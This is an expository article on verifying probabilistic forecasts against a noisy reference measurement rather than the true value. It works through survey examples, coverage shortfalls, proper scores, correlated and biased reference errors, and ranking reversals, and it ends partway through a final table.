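# Scoring probabilistic forecasts against a noisy reference measurement instead of the true value

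## What is being compared: forecast, truth and reference

A probabilistic forecast states how likely the possible values of an unknown quantity are, or gives a range with a probability attached. Weather services issue such forecasts for temperature and wind, central banks for inflation, and election forecasters for vote shares. Meteorologists evaluate forecasts by comparing them with outcomes, which they call verification. The usual theory of verification assumes that the outcome is known, but people nearly always have only a measurement of it, such as a thermometer reading, an early estimate of national income, or a survey result. Some of the difference between the forecast and the measurement therefore comes from measurement error.

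Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, remark that only a few studies of forecast evaluation have dealt with imperfect observations. They start from data assimilation, which estimates the present state of the atmosphere from a model and observations, and treats both as imperfect views of a hidden true state.

Write X for the truth, the value that the forecast is about and that nobody observes exactly. Write Y for the reference, the measured value against which someone scores the forecast. The simplest model connecting them is

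Y = X + reference error,

where the reference error averages zero, has standard deviation ω, and is independent both of X and of the forecast. Bessac and Naveau work mostly with this model and a normal (bell-shaped) error, and also with one in which the error multiplies the truth. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, connect the problem with errors-in-variables models, which statisticians use when the variables in a regression carry measurement error.

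The forecast error is X minus the centre of the forecast, and its standard deviation is σ. This is different from how much X itself varies from one occasion to the next. The error ratio, r = ω/σ, is the size of the reference error relative to the forecast error. The variances of independent errors add, so r² is often more useful than r.

### A survey as the reference

Suppose a forecaster predicts, months ahead, what share of a country's adults will think the voting age should fall to 16. The forecast is a normal distribution centred on 40%, and over many such questions the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 4.9 points, either side of the centre, from 35.1% to 44.9%.

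When the time comes, a polling firm asks 10,000 randomly chosen adults. The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.4 and n = 10,000 is 0.0049, or about half a percentage point. So ω = 0.5 and, with σ = 2.5, r = 0.2 and r² = 0.04.

Here, the truth X is the share that a census would find by asking every adult the same question, in the same words, on the same day. If X were instead defined as what people "really" think, regardless of the wording, the reference error would be larger.

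### Coverage, calibration and proper scores

A prediction interval is a range that, according to the forecaster, contains the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of such intervals, over many forecasts, that contain the outcome. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes coverage from calibration, which concerns stated probabilities at every level. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 30%, about 30% of them happen. A forecaster can have correct coverage at 95% and be miscalibrated at 50%. Coverage in this sense is also an average over cases, so intervals that contain the outcome 99% of the time on easy questions and 91% on hard ones have 95% coverage if the two kinds are equally common.

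Haußmann and colleagues concentrate on predictions of observable outcomes because anyone can check whether a new observation fell inside an interval without knowing the unobservable true parameters. When the reference is noisy, coverage can mean either the share of intervals that contain the true value X or the share that contain the reference measurement Y, and only the second can be counted directly.

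Coverage is a poor guide on its own. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated 100,000 steps of a process whose predictability changes from step to step and compared several ways of making 95% intervals. One method achieved 94.98% coverage with the smallest average width, 3.79, but its intervals collapsed to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. Intervals taken from the process's actual distribution had 95.01% coverage and a slightly larger average width, 4.00. Judging by coverage and width would therefore wrongly rank the first method above the actual distribution.

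The remedy is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule S turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Let S(P, Q) be the average penalty of a forecaster who states the distribution P when the outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no forecaster can expect to do better than by stating the actual distribution. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use this convention, in which lower is better; Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their formulas have the opposite sign.

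Gneiting and Raftery also show what goes wrong when a score is improper. They took 16,015 records of two-day-ahead forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, whose spreads were generally too narrow, and looked for the multiple of the spread that scored best. The best multiple was 1.62 under the CRPS, a proper score defined below, and 2.41 under the log score, which is also proper. It was 0.05 under an intuitive but improper score, the density that the forecast placed on the observed value, so a forecaster maximizing that score would make an already too narrow spread 20 times narrower.

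The discussion below uses three proper scores. In each formula, y is the value the scorer plugs in. The scorer wants to use the true value X but has only the noisy reference Y. For example, a survey might find 45.0% when the true share, unknown to everyone, is 44.5%. The reference error is then half a percentage point, or one standard error, which is not unusual.

The **interval score** applies to a central interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α:

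interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y lies outside).

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each point by which the result falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score. The forecaster's interval is 9.8 points wide and ends at 44.9. The survey result lies 0.1 points outside it, so the score is 9.8 + 40 × 0.1 = 13.8.

The **CRPS**, or continuous ranked probability score, uses the whole distribution. With F(x) for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x,

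CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals one if y is at most x and zero otherwise. It measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and a step at the observed value. The result is in the units of the forecast quantity, and for a forecast that is a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error. For a normal forecast with centre μ and standard deviation σ there is a closed form. Put z = (y − μ)/σ and write φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. Then

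CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

For the survey result, z = (45 − 40)/2.5 = 2, so the bracketed term is 1.909 + 0.108 − 0.564 = 1.453. Multiplying by 2.5 gives a CRPS of 3.63 points.

The **log score** is minus the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the observed value. For a normal forecast,

log score = log σ + z²/2 + ½ log 2π,

which comes to 0.916 + 2 + 0.919 = 3.84. The level has no meaning by itself (with shares written as 0.40 in place of 40 it would be 4.6 lower), but differences between forecasters do.

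With the true share of 44.5% in the formulas, z is 1.8 and the value lies inside the interval:

| Score (lower is better) | Against the reading, 45.0% | Against the truth, 44.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Interval score | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| CRPS | 3.63 | 3.16 |
| Log score | 3.84 | 3.46 |

The forecaster looks worse on all three scores because of an error in the survey. If the survey had erred by the same amount in the other direction and found 44.0%, the CRPS and the log score would have been too low and the interval score would have stayed at 9.8. Over many forecasts, the effects of errors in the two directions don't cancel. All three penalties are convex in y, so noise in y raises their average by an amount that depends on r.

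### Where reference error comes from

Instruments are the obvious source of error in the reference. A thermometer has limited precision, and an anemometer may have drifted since its last calibration. When Bessac and Naveau scored a weather model against wind measurements from a ground station in Wisconsin, they drew a band of uncertainty around both the measured series and the model's.

Sampling error arises when the reference is based on only part of a population, as in the survey. It is the easiest kind of error to handle because, for a random sample, the formula above gives ω in advance. Haußmann and colleagues plot a textbook example using yes-or-no draws with a true share of 35%. After one draw, the estimate is hardly better than a guess, but after 10,000 draws, its distribution has a narrow peak around the true share.

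Errors in economic figures show up later as revisions. A statistical office publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP within weeks, from incomplete returns, and revises it as tax records and annual surveys arrive. The same forecast can score quite differently against the first estimate and against the revised figure three years later. The revised figure is still a reference, presumably with a smaller ω. Some revisions also change the definition of GDP, and therefore X itself.

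The least visible kind of error comes from measuring a slightly different quantity from the one forecast. The weather model in Bessac and Naveau's example works on a grid of squares 25 kilometres across, but the station stands at one point in one square, so even a perfect anemometer would not record the square's average wind. Meteorologists call this representativeness error. The survey has the same problem if the forecast was about all adults and the firm reached only those who answer calls from unknown numbers.

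*Learning Data-driven Surrogate and Correction Models for Satellite Observations* (2026) describes how several sources of error add up in one measurement. Comparing a satellite reading with a model of the atmosphere requires a function that computes, from the model's state, what the satellite should register. The difference between the reading and the computed value comes partly from the instrument, and a better satellite would remove only that part. The rest comes from the model's coarse representation of a continuous atmosphere and from the inexactness of the function.

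The simple model fits some of these sources better than others. It fits random sampling well, because the errors average zero and are unrelated to the forecast. A badly placed station or a slanted question produces an error with the same sign every time. A larger sample will not remove that error, and ω alone does not describe it. There may also be more than one possible reference. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) scores forecasts of extreme heat against two: ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and HRES-fc0, the starting state of a high-resolution weather forecast. It treats each in turn as the truth and the difference between them as the other's error. This gives a usable ω when nobody can tell which dataset is better, but it cannot detect an error common to both.

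### Forecasting the truth or forecasting the reading

A forecaster who knows that the forecast will be scored against a survey of 10,000 people could predict either the share of adults who will hold the opinion or the figure the polling firm will publish. The best forecasts of the two differ because the published figure has sampling error in addition to all the uncertainty about the true share. For additive error, *Properization* (2018) gives the general rule that the best forecast of the reading is the forecast of the truth convolved with the error distribution, which is the distribution of the sum of the two independent quantities. For normal distributions the variances add, so the standard deviation here rises from 2.5 to √(2.5² + 0.5²) = 2.55 points, and the 95% interval widens from plus or minus 4.9 points to plus or minus 5.0.

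A difference of a tenth of a point hardly matters, but the difference is larger if the firm asks only 400 people, which makes the standard error about 2.5 points and r equal to 1. The correct 95% interval is then plus or minus 4.9 points for the truth and plus or minus 6.9 for the reading. A forecaster who gives the interval for the truth will see far more than one reading in twenty fall outside it and will look overconfident, despite having made no mistake about public opinion. Bessac and Naveau illustrate the same effect with a truth of variance 2 and measurements of variance 3, where the perfect forecast of the truth appears too narrow.

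A proper score does not protect against this. Propriety applies to whatever value goes into the formula, so when that value is Y, the forecaster who states the distribution of Y has the lowest expected score. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, note that noise generally favours more dispersed forecasts. They call a rule proper with respect to the noise if the forecaster who states the distribution of the truth has the lowest expected score on noisy data.

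The main argument for scoring forecasts against the truth is that the truth is what their users want to know. A farmer wants to know whether the field will freeze, and cares about the thermometer only as evidence of that. At a verification workshop of the European weather centre, ECMWF (2007), one speaker's slides labelled the error against the observation "What we measure" and the error against the truth "What we want to measure". Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, adds that ordinary scores can favour a forecaster whose forecasts of the truth are worse, and can hide real changes in skill when the quality of the observations changes over time. The survey illustrates the second problem. If the firm raises its sample from 1,000 people to 10,000, the typical distance between forecast and reading falls from about 2.94 points to 2.55, so a forecaster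 whose skill has not changed appears to have improved.

There is a decent case for using the reading as the target too. A bet or an insurance contract pays out on the published figure, so a client who holds one wants a forecast of that figure, sampling error included. The reading is also the only one of the two that anyone can check without further assumptions. Scoring against the truth requires a value for ω, and a scorer who sets it too high will attribute some of the forecaster's errors to the measurement. Ordinary proper scores work unchanged when the reading is the target.

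Forecasters should know before they submit whether they are predicting the true value or the reference measurement, since it would be unfair to penalize someone told to predict the truth for leaving out measurement noise. The true value seems the better target for most scientific and public uses, because forecasting the measurement well also takes some knowledge of how it is made. If two people understand public opinion equally well but only one knows the polling firm's sample size, that person would score better at forecasting the poll result.

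## How a small reference error changes coverage and scores

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how uncertain the truth is. Each forecast is a normal distribution with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and over many occasions the truth X scatters around μ with that same standard deviation, so 95% of the 95% intervals contain X. If the forecasts are scored against a reference Y, whose error is normal, averages zero and is independent of both X and the forecast, the forecaster will look slightly worse than they are. When the reference error has standard deviation σ/5, measured coverage falls by about half a percentage point and the score worsens by about 2%. If the reference error is related to the forecast error, the effect can be several times larger and can go the other way.

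Apart from results credited to a named source, the formulas and numbers below are original calculations from this model.

### Coverage

The distance that the scorer observes is

Y − μ = (X − μ) + (Y − X),

the forecast error plus the reference error. Because the two are independent, Y − μ has variance σ² + ω² = σ²(1 + r²). Bowler (2007), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, uses the same relation for wind forecasts: the mean squared distance between forecast and observation is the forecast's mean squared distance from the truth plus the observation's.

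The interval runs from μ − zσ to μ + zσ, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. In standard deviations of Y − μ, its ends are only z/√(1 + r²) from the centre, so

coverage against Y = 2Φ(z/√(1 + r²)) − 1.

For small r, z/√(1 + r²) is about z − zr²/2. It is as if each end of the interval had moved inwards by zr²/2, at a place where the normal curve has height φ(z). The two ends together lose

shortfall in coverage ≈ zφ(z)r².

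For a 95% interval, zφ(z) is 0.115. In the survey example, r² is 0.04, so the shortfall is 0.04 × 0.115 = 0.0046 and coverage against the survey is 94.5%. Over 1,000 such surveys, the scorer would count about 55 misses instead of 50.

Psychologists have checked the same formula in research on replication. Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, finds that the 95% confidence interval from one experiment contains the mean from an exact repeat 83.4% of the time. Here the population mean is the truth, the interval is the forecast and the repeat's mean is the reference. Both samples are the same size, so r = 1, and the difference between the two means has √2 times the standard deviation of either. In an internet study that Cumming describes, most of the researchers seemed to believe that the figure was 95%.

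Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, let the two sample sizes differ, which makes r² the size of the original sample divided by the size of the repeat. They simulated 50,000 pairs of experiments for each of 25 combinations of sample sizes. With 25 people in the original and 500 in the repeat, the intervals contained 94.6% of the repeat means, and the formula gives 94.4%. With 50 and 250, both figures are 92.6%. With 500 and 25, where the reference is much less precise than the forecast, the simulation gave 32.9% and the formula gives 33.1%. All 25 results are within one percentage point of the formula. The largest gaps occur with original samples of 25, probably because the standard deviation must also be estimated from those few cases, and the interval is widened to allow for it. Cumming reports a similar rise in coverage, from 83.4% to 84.5%, for samples of 20.

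The loss of coverage depends on the level of the interval. The product zφ(z) is largest at z = 1, which corresponds to a 68% interval, so at r = 0.2 that interval loses one percentage point, twice as much as the 95% interval. At r = 1 the 68% interval's coverage falls to about 52%, which Cumming compares to a coin toss on whether the next mean will land inside.

High-probability intervals lose less coverage, but their misses increase by a larger proportion. At r = 0.2, misses rise by about 9% for a 95% interval, about 15% for a 99% interval, and about 25% for a 99.9% interval (from one in 1,000 to one in 800). Someone who judges forecasts by their rare failures should therefore want a more precise reference than someone who judges them by their 95% intervals.

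Intervals with correct coverage against the reference are also slightly too wide for the truth. If the forecaster had stated a standard deviation of 2.55 points, the 95% intervals would contain the survey result 95.0% of the time and the truth 95.4% of the time. Checking coverage against the survey would not reveal the excess width.

### The log score, the CRPS and the interval score

The log score of a normal forecast depends on y only through (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The average of (Y − μ)² is σ² + ω², where the truth would give σ², so the expected log score rises by exactly

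ω²/(2σ²) = r²/2.

Naveau and Bessac derive the expected score against the truth for this model. They show that Ferro's correction, which subtracts ω²/(2σ²) from the ordinary score, gives the same expected score. In the survey example, the expected log score is 2.335 against the truth and 2.355 against the survey.

For the CRPS, it helps to use a form that Gneiting and Raftery give. Let Z and Z′ be two independent draws from the forecast distribution. Then

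CRPS = E|Z − y| − ½E|Z − Z′|,

the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. The reference appears only in the first term. When Y replaces y, Z − Y is normal with variance 2σ² + ω², and the average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected score is therefore

expected CRPS = (σ/√π)(2√(1 + r²/2) − 1).

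Without reference error, the score is σ/√π, or 1.41 points in the example. For small r, the term in brackets is close to 1 + r²/2, so the score rises by a fraction r²/2. In the example, it rises by 2%, to 1.44 points.

The expected interval score of a calibrated normal forecast is (4/α)φ(z)σ, which for a 95% interval is 4.68σ, or 11.69 points. Reference error raises the expected score to 11.93 points, a fractional increase that is again r²/2 to a first approximation. The interval's width, 9.80 points, does not depend on Y, so the whole increase comes from the expected penalty for misses, which grows by 13%, from 1.89 to 2.13 points.

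| Error ratio r | People surveyed to obtain it | Coverage of a 95% interval | Rise in log score | Rise in CRPS | Rise in interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38,400 | 94.9% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 9,600 | 94.5% | 0.020 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 4,270 | 94.0% | 0.045 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 1,540 | 92.0% | 0.125 | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 384 | 83.4% | 0.500 | 44.9% | 75.4% |

The sample sizes assume a true share of 40% and σ = 2.5 points. The log score column gives amounts, not percentages. Up to about r = 0.3, r²/2 is a close enough approximation for all three scores. Beyond that, the interval score worsens most because it penalizes misses so steeply.

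### Why the effect goes with the square of r

All three scores are convex in y, so the expected score curves upwards when plotted against an error in y. The part of the change proportional to the error cancels on average, because positive and negative errors are equally common. The curvature still raises the average score, and for small errors the increase is about half the curve's second derivative times ω².

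Individual scores therefore change much more than their average. In the survey example, survey error typically raises or lowers a single log score by about 0.2, the value of r, but raises the average by only 0.02.

Because the ratio is squared, even a moderately good reference can be adequate. If the reference is twice as precise as the forecast, its error accounts for a fifth of the variance that the scorer observes. This share falls to about 4% at five times the precision and 1% at ten times. Whether even 1% matters depends on how many forecasts the scorer averages and how small a difference they want to detect.

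The log score of a normal forecast rises by ω²/(2σ²) whatever the shape of the reference error's distribution, but the changes in the CRPS and coverage depend on that shape. Suppose one published survey figure in 100 has a data-entry error of 20 points, up or down, while the rest have their usual error of half a point. That raises ω to about 2.1 points and r to 0.82. The log score rises by r²/2, or 0.34. The CRPS rises by only 14%, compared with 32% under the formula for normal errors, and coverage is 93.6% rather than 87.0%. Coverage counts each wrong figure as at most one miss, however large the error, and the CRPS grows in proportion to a large error while the log score grows with its square. Kleen (2019), in *Scaling and Measurement Error Sensitivity of Scoring Rules for Distribution Forecasts*, accordingly finds that rankings by the CRPS are less sensitive to gross measurement error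 than rankings by the log score.

### Sharp forecasts lose more than vague ones

The error ratio belongs to a pair, a reference and a forecast. The same survey of 10,000 people gives a different r for each forecaster who predicts its result. Suppose three forecasters are all calibrated but know different amounts about public opinion, so that their forecast errors have standard deviations of 5, 2.5 and 1 points. With ω = 0.5:

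| σ, in points | r | Coverage of a 95% interval | Rise in log score | CRPS against the truth | CRPS against the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.005 | 2.82 | 2.84 |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 94.5% | 0.020 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.125 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The best-informed forecaster appears the most overconfident and has the largest increase in every score, both in points and in percentages. The survey may err by half a point, and a sharp forecast's density changes a good deal over that distance, while a vague forecast's density is nearly flat, so its score depends little on which nearby value the scorer uses. For small errors, the expected CRPS rises by ω² times the average density that the forecast placed on the truth, whatever the shape of the forecast. The sharpest forecaster still has a clear lead in the table, though such noise can reverse a lead in other circumstances.

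The survey's error raises the log score by ω²/(2s²), where s is the spread the forecaster states, even if s is wrong. If a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points but the forecaster states 1.25, the score rises by 0.08, four times as much as if the forecaster had correctly stated 2.5. This is in addition to the penalty for overconfidence when the forecast is scored against the true value.

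Bessac and Naveau point out that observation error can matter more for short-range forecasts, whose own errors are smaller. An anemometer may be accurate enough to score a forecaster's wind predictions for five days ahead but too noisy to score the same forecaster's predictions for tomorrow. Observation error also matters more as forecasts improve. If σ halves and the instrument stays the same, r² quadruples, so a reference that was adequate for one generation of forecasts may not be adequate for the next.

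### Errors that the forecast and the reference share

All of this assumes independence. Without it, the variance of the distance between reference and forecast is

variance of Y − μ = σ² + ω² + 2c,

where c is the covariance of the forecast error and the reference error. If their correlation is ρ, then c = ρσω, and dividing by σ² gives 1 + r² + 2ρr. This replaces 1 + r² in the formula for coverage.

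The forecast error is the truth minus the forecast, while the reference error is the reference minus the truth. If the forecast and the survey are both one point too high, the forecast error is −1 and the reference error is +1. A shared mistake therefore makes c negative and brings the reference closer to the forecast than the truth is.

This could easily happen in the survey example if the forecaster relies on earlier polls by the firm that will supply the result. People who answer the firm's calls may be more favourable to change than other adults on some questions and less favourable on others. The old polls and the new one would then err in the same direction on each question, and the forecaster would get credit for predicting the firm's errors.

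With r = 0.2 and ρ = −0.5, the reference's own noise adds 0.04 to the variance and the shared error subtracts 0.20. The standard deviation of Y − μ falls from 2.5 points to 2.29, so coverage against the survey is 96.8%, although the intervals still contain the truth 95% of the time. The expected log score is 0.08 too low and the CRPS is 8% too low. An independent survey of the same precision would instead make the forecaster look worse than they are, by a quarter as much on either score.

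The two effects differ in size because 2ρr is proportional to r, while the independent term is r². When r is small, even a weak correlation has a larger effect than the independent noise. The two effects cancel at ρ = −r/2, which is a correlation of only −0.1 in this example. If r is known to be 0.2 but ρ is unknown, the measured coverage of a calibrated forecaster could be anywhere from 89.8% to 98.6%. Halving ω removes three quarters of the independent effect but only half of the shared one.

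A positive ρ would make forecasts look worse, and with ρ = 0.5 coverage would be 92.2%. This would require a reference error that tends to be positive when the truth is above the forecast and negative when it is below. The reverse seems more common, because people who compile references often fill gaps with what they expected. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) note in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* that estimates of US GDP rest partly on extrapolation, since the statistical office collects some of the census data only every five years. A forecaster who extrapolates the same trends would presumably share some of the error. Weather services face the same problem when they score a forecast against an analysis, which is their own best estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Bowler put the correlation between forecast and analysis errors at 0.83 for wind forecasts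 12 hours ahead.

Hoga and Dimitriadis assume that the reference is conditionally unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero given the information available when the forecast was made. This is weaker than independence because the error can still be correlated with whatever the forecaster failed to foresee. They show that this assumption is enough for comparing forecasts of an average by squared error, but the example with ρ = −0.5 shows that it is not enough for measuring coverage correctly.

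### A forecast whose data are part of the reference

When the reference includes the cases used to make the forecast, the error they share can be calculated exactly. Suppose a forecaster asks 400 randomly chosen adults a yes-or-no question and gives a 95% interval for the share of all adults who would say yes. A polling firm then extends the survey to 10,000 people, including the original 400, and a scorer checks the interval against the share in the full sample.

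Let m be the share among the first 400 and m′ the share among the 9,600 who came later. The final figure is

Y = 0.04m + 0.96m′, so Y − m = 0.96(m′ − m).

If S² is the variance of a single answer, the forecast error has variance σ² = S²/400 and the reference error has variance ω² = S²/10,000. The variance of Y − m is

0.96² × S²(1/400 + 1/9,600) = S²(1/400 − 1/10,000) = σ² − ω².

The reference error now reduces the variance, whereas an independent error would increase it. In the notation above, c = −ω², because the reference includes 4% of the forecaster's sampling error. As before, r² is 400/10,000 = 0.04, and coverage is 2Φ(1.96/√0.96) − 1 = 95.5%. If the reference had sampled 10,000 different people, coverage would have been 94.5%.

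Either way, the discrepancy is half a percentage point, and few scorers would notice it. It grows quickly as the forecast's cases make up more of the reference:

| Size of the forecast's sample relative to the reference's | Coverage, separate samples | Coverage, forecast's sample inside the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| 4% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 97.6% |
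| 50% | 89.0% | 99.4% |

The forecaster has stated the uncertainty about the population correctly, but a scorer who sees 97.6% coverage might conclude that the intervals are too wide. The simplest remedy is to leave out the 400 and check the interval against the other 9,600. This makes the formula for independent errors apply again and raises r² only from 0.040 to 0.042.

The calculation depends on which quantity counts as the truth. If the scorer cares only about those 10,000 people, for instance because they are all the members of a union, then Y is the truth and there is no reference error. The forecaster's interval then really is about 2% too wide, by a factor of 1/√(1 − 400/10,000). Survey statisticians call the square root the finite population correction.

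Laboratories that compare their measurements have the same problem. In *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002) consider national institutes that measure one travelling standard in turn. One of their two procedures uses a weighted mean of the results as the reference value, so each institute's measurement contributes to the value used to judge it. The BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, advises analysts to account for the correlation between an institute's result and the reference value. If the results are independent and each is weighted in inverse proportion to its variance, analysts subtract the reference value's variance from the institute's, as in the nested survey.

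### A reference with a constant bias

A reference can have a constant error b as well as a random one. Slanted question wording, for example, might add half a point to the share in favour every time. If the forecaster has no bias, a small constant error lowers coverage about as much as a random error of the same size. Coverage falls by about zφ(z)b²/σ², so a constant error of 0.5 points reduces the coverage of the 95% interval to 94.5%, as does a random error with ω = 0.5. With both errors, coverage is 94.1%.

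Most forecasters have some bias, however, and then the two biases interact. Let a be the average of X − μ, which is positive for a forecaster who tends to predict too low a value. The average squared distance between reference and forecast is

σ² + ω² + 2c + (a + b)²,

and the last term expands to a² + 2ab + b². Only a² is the forecaster's doing. The cross term 2ab is proportional to b, so for a small b it usually outweighs b², and its sign depends on whether the two biases reinforce or offset each other in the scorer's records.

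A survey that is off by half a point can give two equally good forecasters different scores. Suppose one forecaster is on average a point too low and the other a point too high. Both correctly state a standard deviation of 2.5 points for the scatter around their bias. The survey is half a point too high, with negligible random error. Against the truth, each forecaster has a coverage of 93.1% and loses 0.08 in log score through bias. Against the survey, the forecaster who is too low appears to be off by 1.5 points, with a coverage of 90.8% and a loss of 0.18. The one who is too high appears to be off by only half a point, with a coverage of 94.5% and a loss of 0.02.

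Comparing more forecasts with the same reference cannot separate a from b, because the average of Y − μ estimates only their sum, a + b. Likewise, the variance of Y − μ estimates only the total σ² + ω² + 2c. Separating the terms requires other information, such as a second reference with different faults or a study of how the polling firm's wording affects answers.

Averaging many measurements into one reference value reduces only the errors that differ between them. Bellprat, Massonnet and colleagues work this out for satellite measurements of sea-surface temperature in *Uncertainty propagation in observational references to climate model scales*. When sensor noise is unrelated from place to place and day to day, averaging divides it by the square root of the number of measurements. An error in the algorithm that turns satellite signals into temperatures may affect every measurement alike,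 in which case averaging doesn't reduce it.

Errors due to weather systems are in between, and the result depends on how far they extend. Bellprat and colleagues start from an uncertainty of 0.22 degrees at a single grid point in a region of the tropical Pacific used to track El Niño. If errors are correlated over about 100 kilometres and one day, the uncertainty of the region's monthly average is 0.007 degrees, which they consider too small. If errors are correlated over 1,000 kilometres and ten days, it is 0.076 degrees, closer to the typical disagreement of about 0.1 degrees among four datasets. For the same forecasts, the choice between these two assumptions changes r by a factor of 11 and r² by a factor of more than 100.

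## Whether a noisy reference can change which forecaster wins

Errors in the reference change which of two forecasters wins only if they worsen the better forecaster's score more than the other's, and the difference exceeds the lead the better forecaster would have if scored against the true value. When the reference is five times as precise as the forecasts, its errors can reverse only small leads, unless one forecaster shares those errors or some readings are badly wrong. The best-informed forecaster can come last when the reference is no more precise than the forecasts.

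Formulas and numbers without a named source are original calculations. They assume normal distributions and, unless stated otherwise, an independent reference error.

### Correct forecasts of the truth can lose

Ferro warned that ordinary scores can rank a worse forecast of the truth above a better one. A proper score computed from the noisy reference Y is best on average for a forecaster who states the distribution of Y, which is wider than the distribution of the true value.

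Suppose two forecasters always give the same centre, and the truth scatters around it with σ = 1. One forecaster correctly states a spread of 1. The other states 1.118, which is √(1 + 0.25), the spread of the readings when ω = 0.5. Leaving out the constant ½ log 2π, a forecaster who states the spread s has an expected log score against the reference of

log s + (σ² + ω²)/(2s²).

Against the noisy reference, the correct forecaster scores 1.25/2 = 0.625 and the forecaster with the wrong spread scores 0.112 + 0.500 = 0.612, so the one with the wrong spread wins. Against the truth, the term ω² drops out and the scores are 0.500 and 0.512, so the correct forecaster wins.

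A forecaster can win without knowing anything about the reference, because someone who is simply underconfident by 12% would get the same score as someone who carefully allowed for measurement error.

| r | Spread of the readings | Against Y: states 1 | Against Y: states the wider spread | Against X: states 1 | Against X: states the wider spread | Widest spread that beats 1 against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
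| 0.2 | 1.020 | 0.5200 | 0.5196 | 0.5000 | 0.5004 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.6250 | 0.6116 | 0.5000 | 0.5116 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.0000 | 0.8466 | 0.5000 | 0.5966 | 2.22 |

At r = 0.2, the wrong forecaster leads by 0.0004. For small r, the gaps against Y and against X are both about r⁴/4, so halving r divides them by 16. The last column shows how wide a forecast can be and still beat the correct one. For small r, that limit is wider than the correct forecast by a fraction of about r², which is 4% at r = 0.2. Even a forecaster at that limit scores only 0.0015 worse against the truth than the correct one, so a user who picked the wrong winner would lose very little.

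A lead this small is also hard to detect. At r = 0.2, the difference between the two forecasters' log scores has a standard deviation of about 0.028 across readings. A scorer would need about 21,000 independent forecasts for the average difference to reach two standard errors. At r = 0.5, about 700 would be enough.

The CRPS and the interval score produce the same reversal. At r = 0.5, the wider forecaster leads by 0.3% of the score on the CRPS and by 2.4% on the interval score for a 95% interval. At r = 0.2, the leads are 0.01% and 0.07%.

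The wider forecaster does worse on most readings. At r = 0.5, it has the better log score on only 34% of them, those furthest from the centre, but it gains more on those than it loses on the rest. Naveau and Bessac point out that log scores have a skewed distribution in this model, and they doubt that the average is always the best summary. Counting wins would be worse because it rewards overconfidence. Even when scored against the true value, a forecaster who states a standard deviation of 0.9 beats one who correctly states 1 about 66% of the time.

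The r⁴/4 rule applies when one of the forecasters is exactly right, which is rare. If both are wrong, the noise can overturn a larger lead. In the survey example, with σ = 2.5 points and ω = 0.5, suppose an overconfident forecaster states a spread of 2.05 points and an underconfident one states 3.25. Against the truth, the overconfident forecaster is ahead by 0.013 in log score. The reference error worsens that forecaster's score by 0.030 and the underconfident forecaster's by only 0.012, so against the survey the underconfident forecaster is ahead by 0.005. The reversed lead is more than 30 times the one in the first row of the table, at the same r. It is still small, and with a few hundred forecasts the scorer could not tell these two forecasters apart using either the truth or the survey.

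### When the quality of the reference changes

The other problem Ferro raises, that scores change with the quality of the reference, can make a real improvement look like a decline. Suppose a forecaster's errors shrink from 2.5 points to 2.3 from one year to the next, while the polling firm cuts its sample from 10,000 people to 1,000. The forecaster's CRPS would improve from 1.41 points to 1.30 against the truth, but against the surveys it would worsen from 1.44 to 1.58, and the log score would worsen from 2.36 to 2.48.

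Noise in the reference does less harm to a comparison between two forecasters who predict the same surveys, because it affects both of their scores. It matters more when they answer different questions. In a tournament where entrants choose what to predict, someone who picked questions with small polls would be at a disadvantage because those polls are noisier. Bach and colleagues note that a proper score does not guarantee an accurate ranking when forecasts are scored against references with different amounts of noise. To rank them accurately, the scorer must adjust the score at each noise level so that its expected value is the same as it would be without noise.

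### The best-informed forecaster can come last

The forecasters in the first example were equally well informed and differed only in the spread they stated. Noise can also reverse the order of forecasters who all state their uncertainty correctly but know different amounts. For example, the three calibrated forecasters from the previous section, whose errors have standard deviations of 5, 2.5 and 1 points, could be scored against a survey of only 384 people, so that ω = 2.5.

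| σ, in points | Log score against X | Log score against Y | CRPS against X | CRPS against Y | Interval score against X | Interval score against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.03 | 3.15 | 2.82 | 3.16 | 23.4 | 26.8 |
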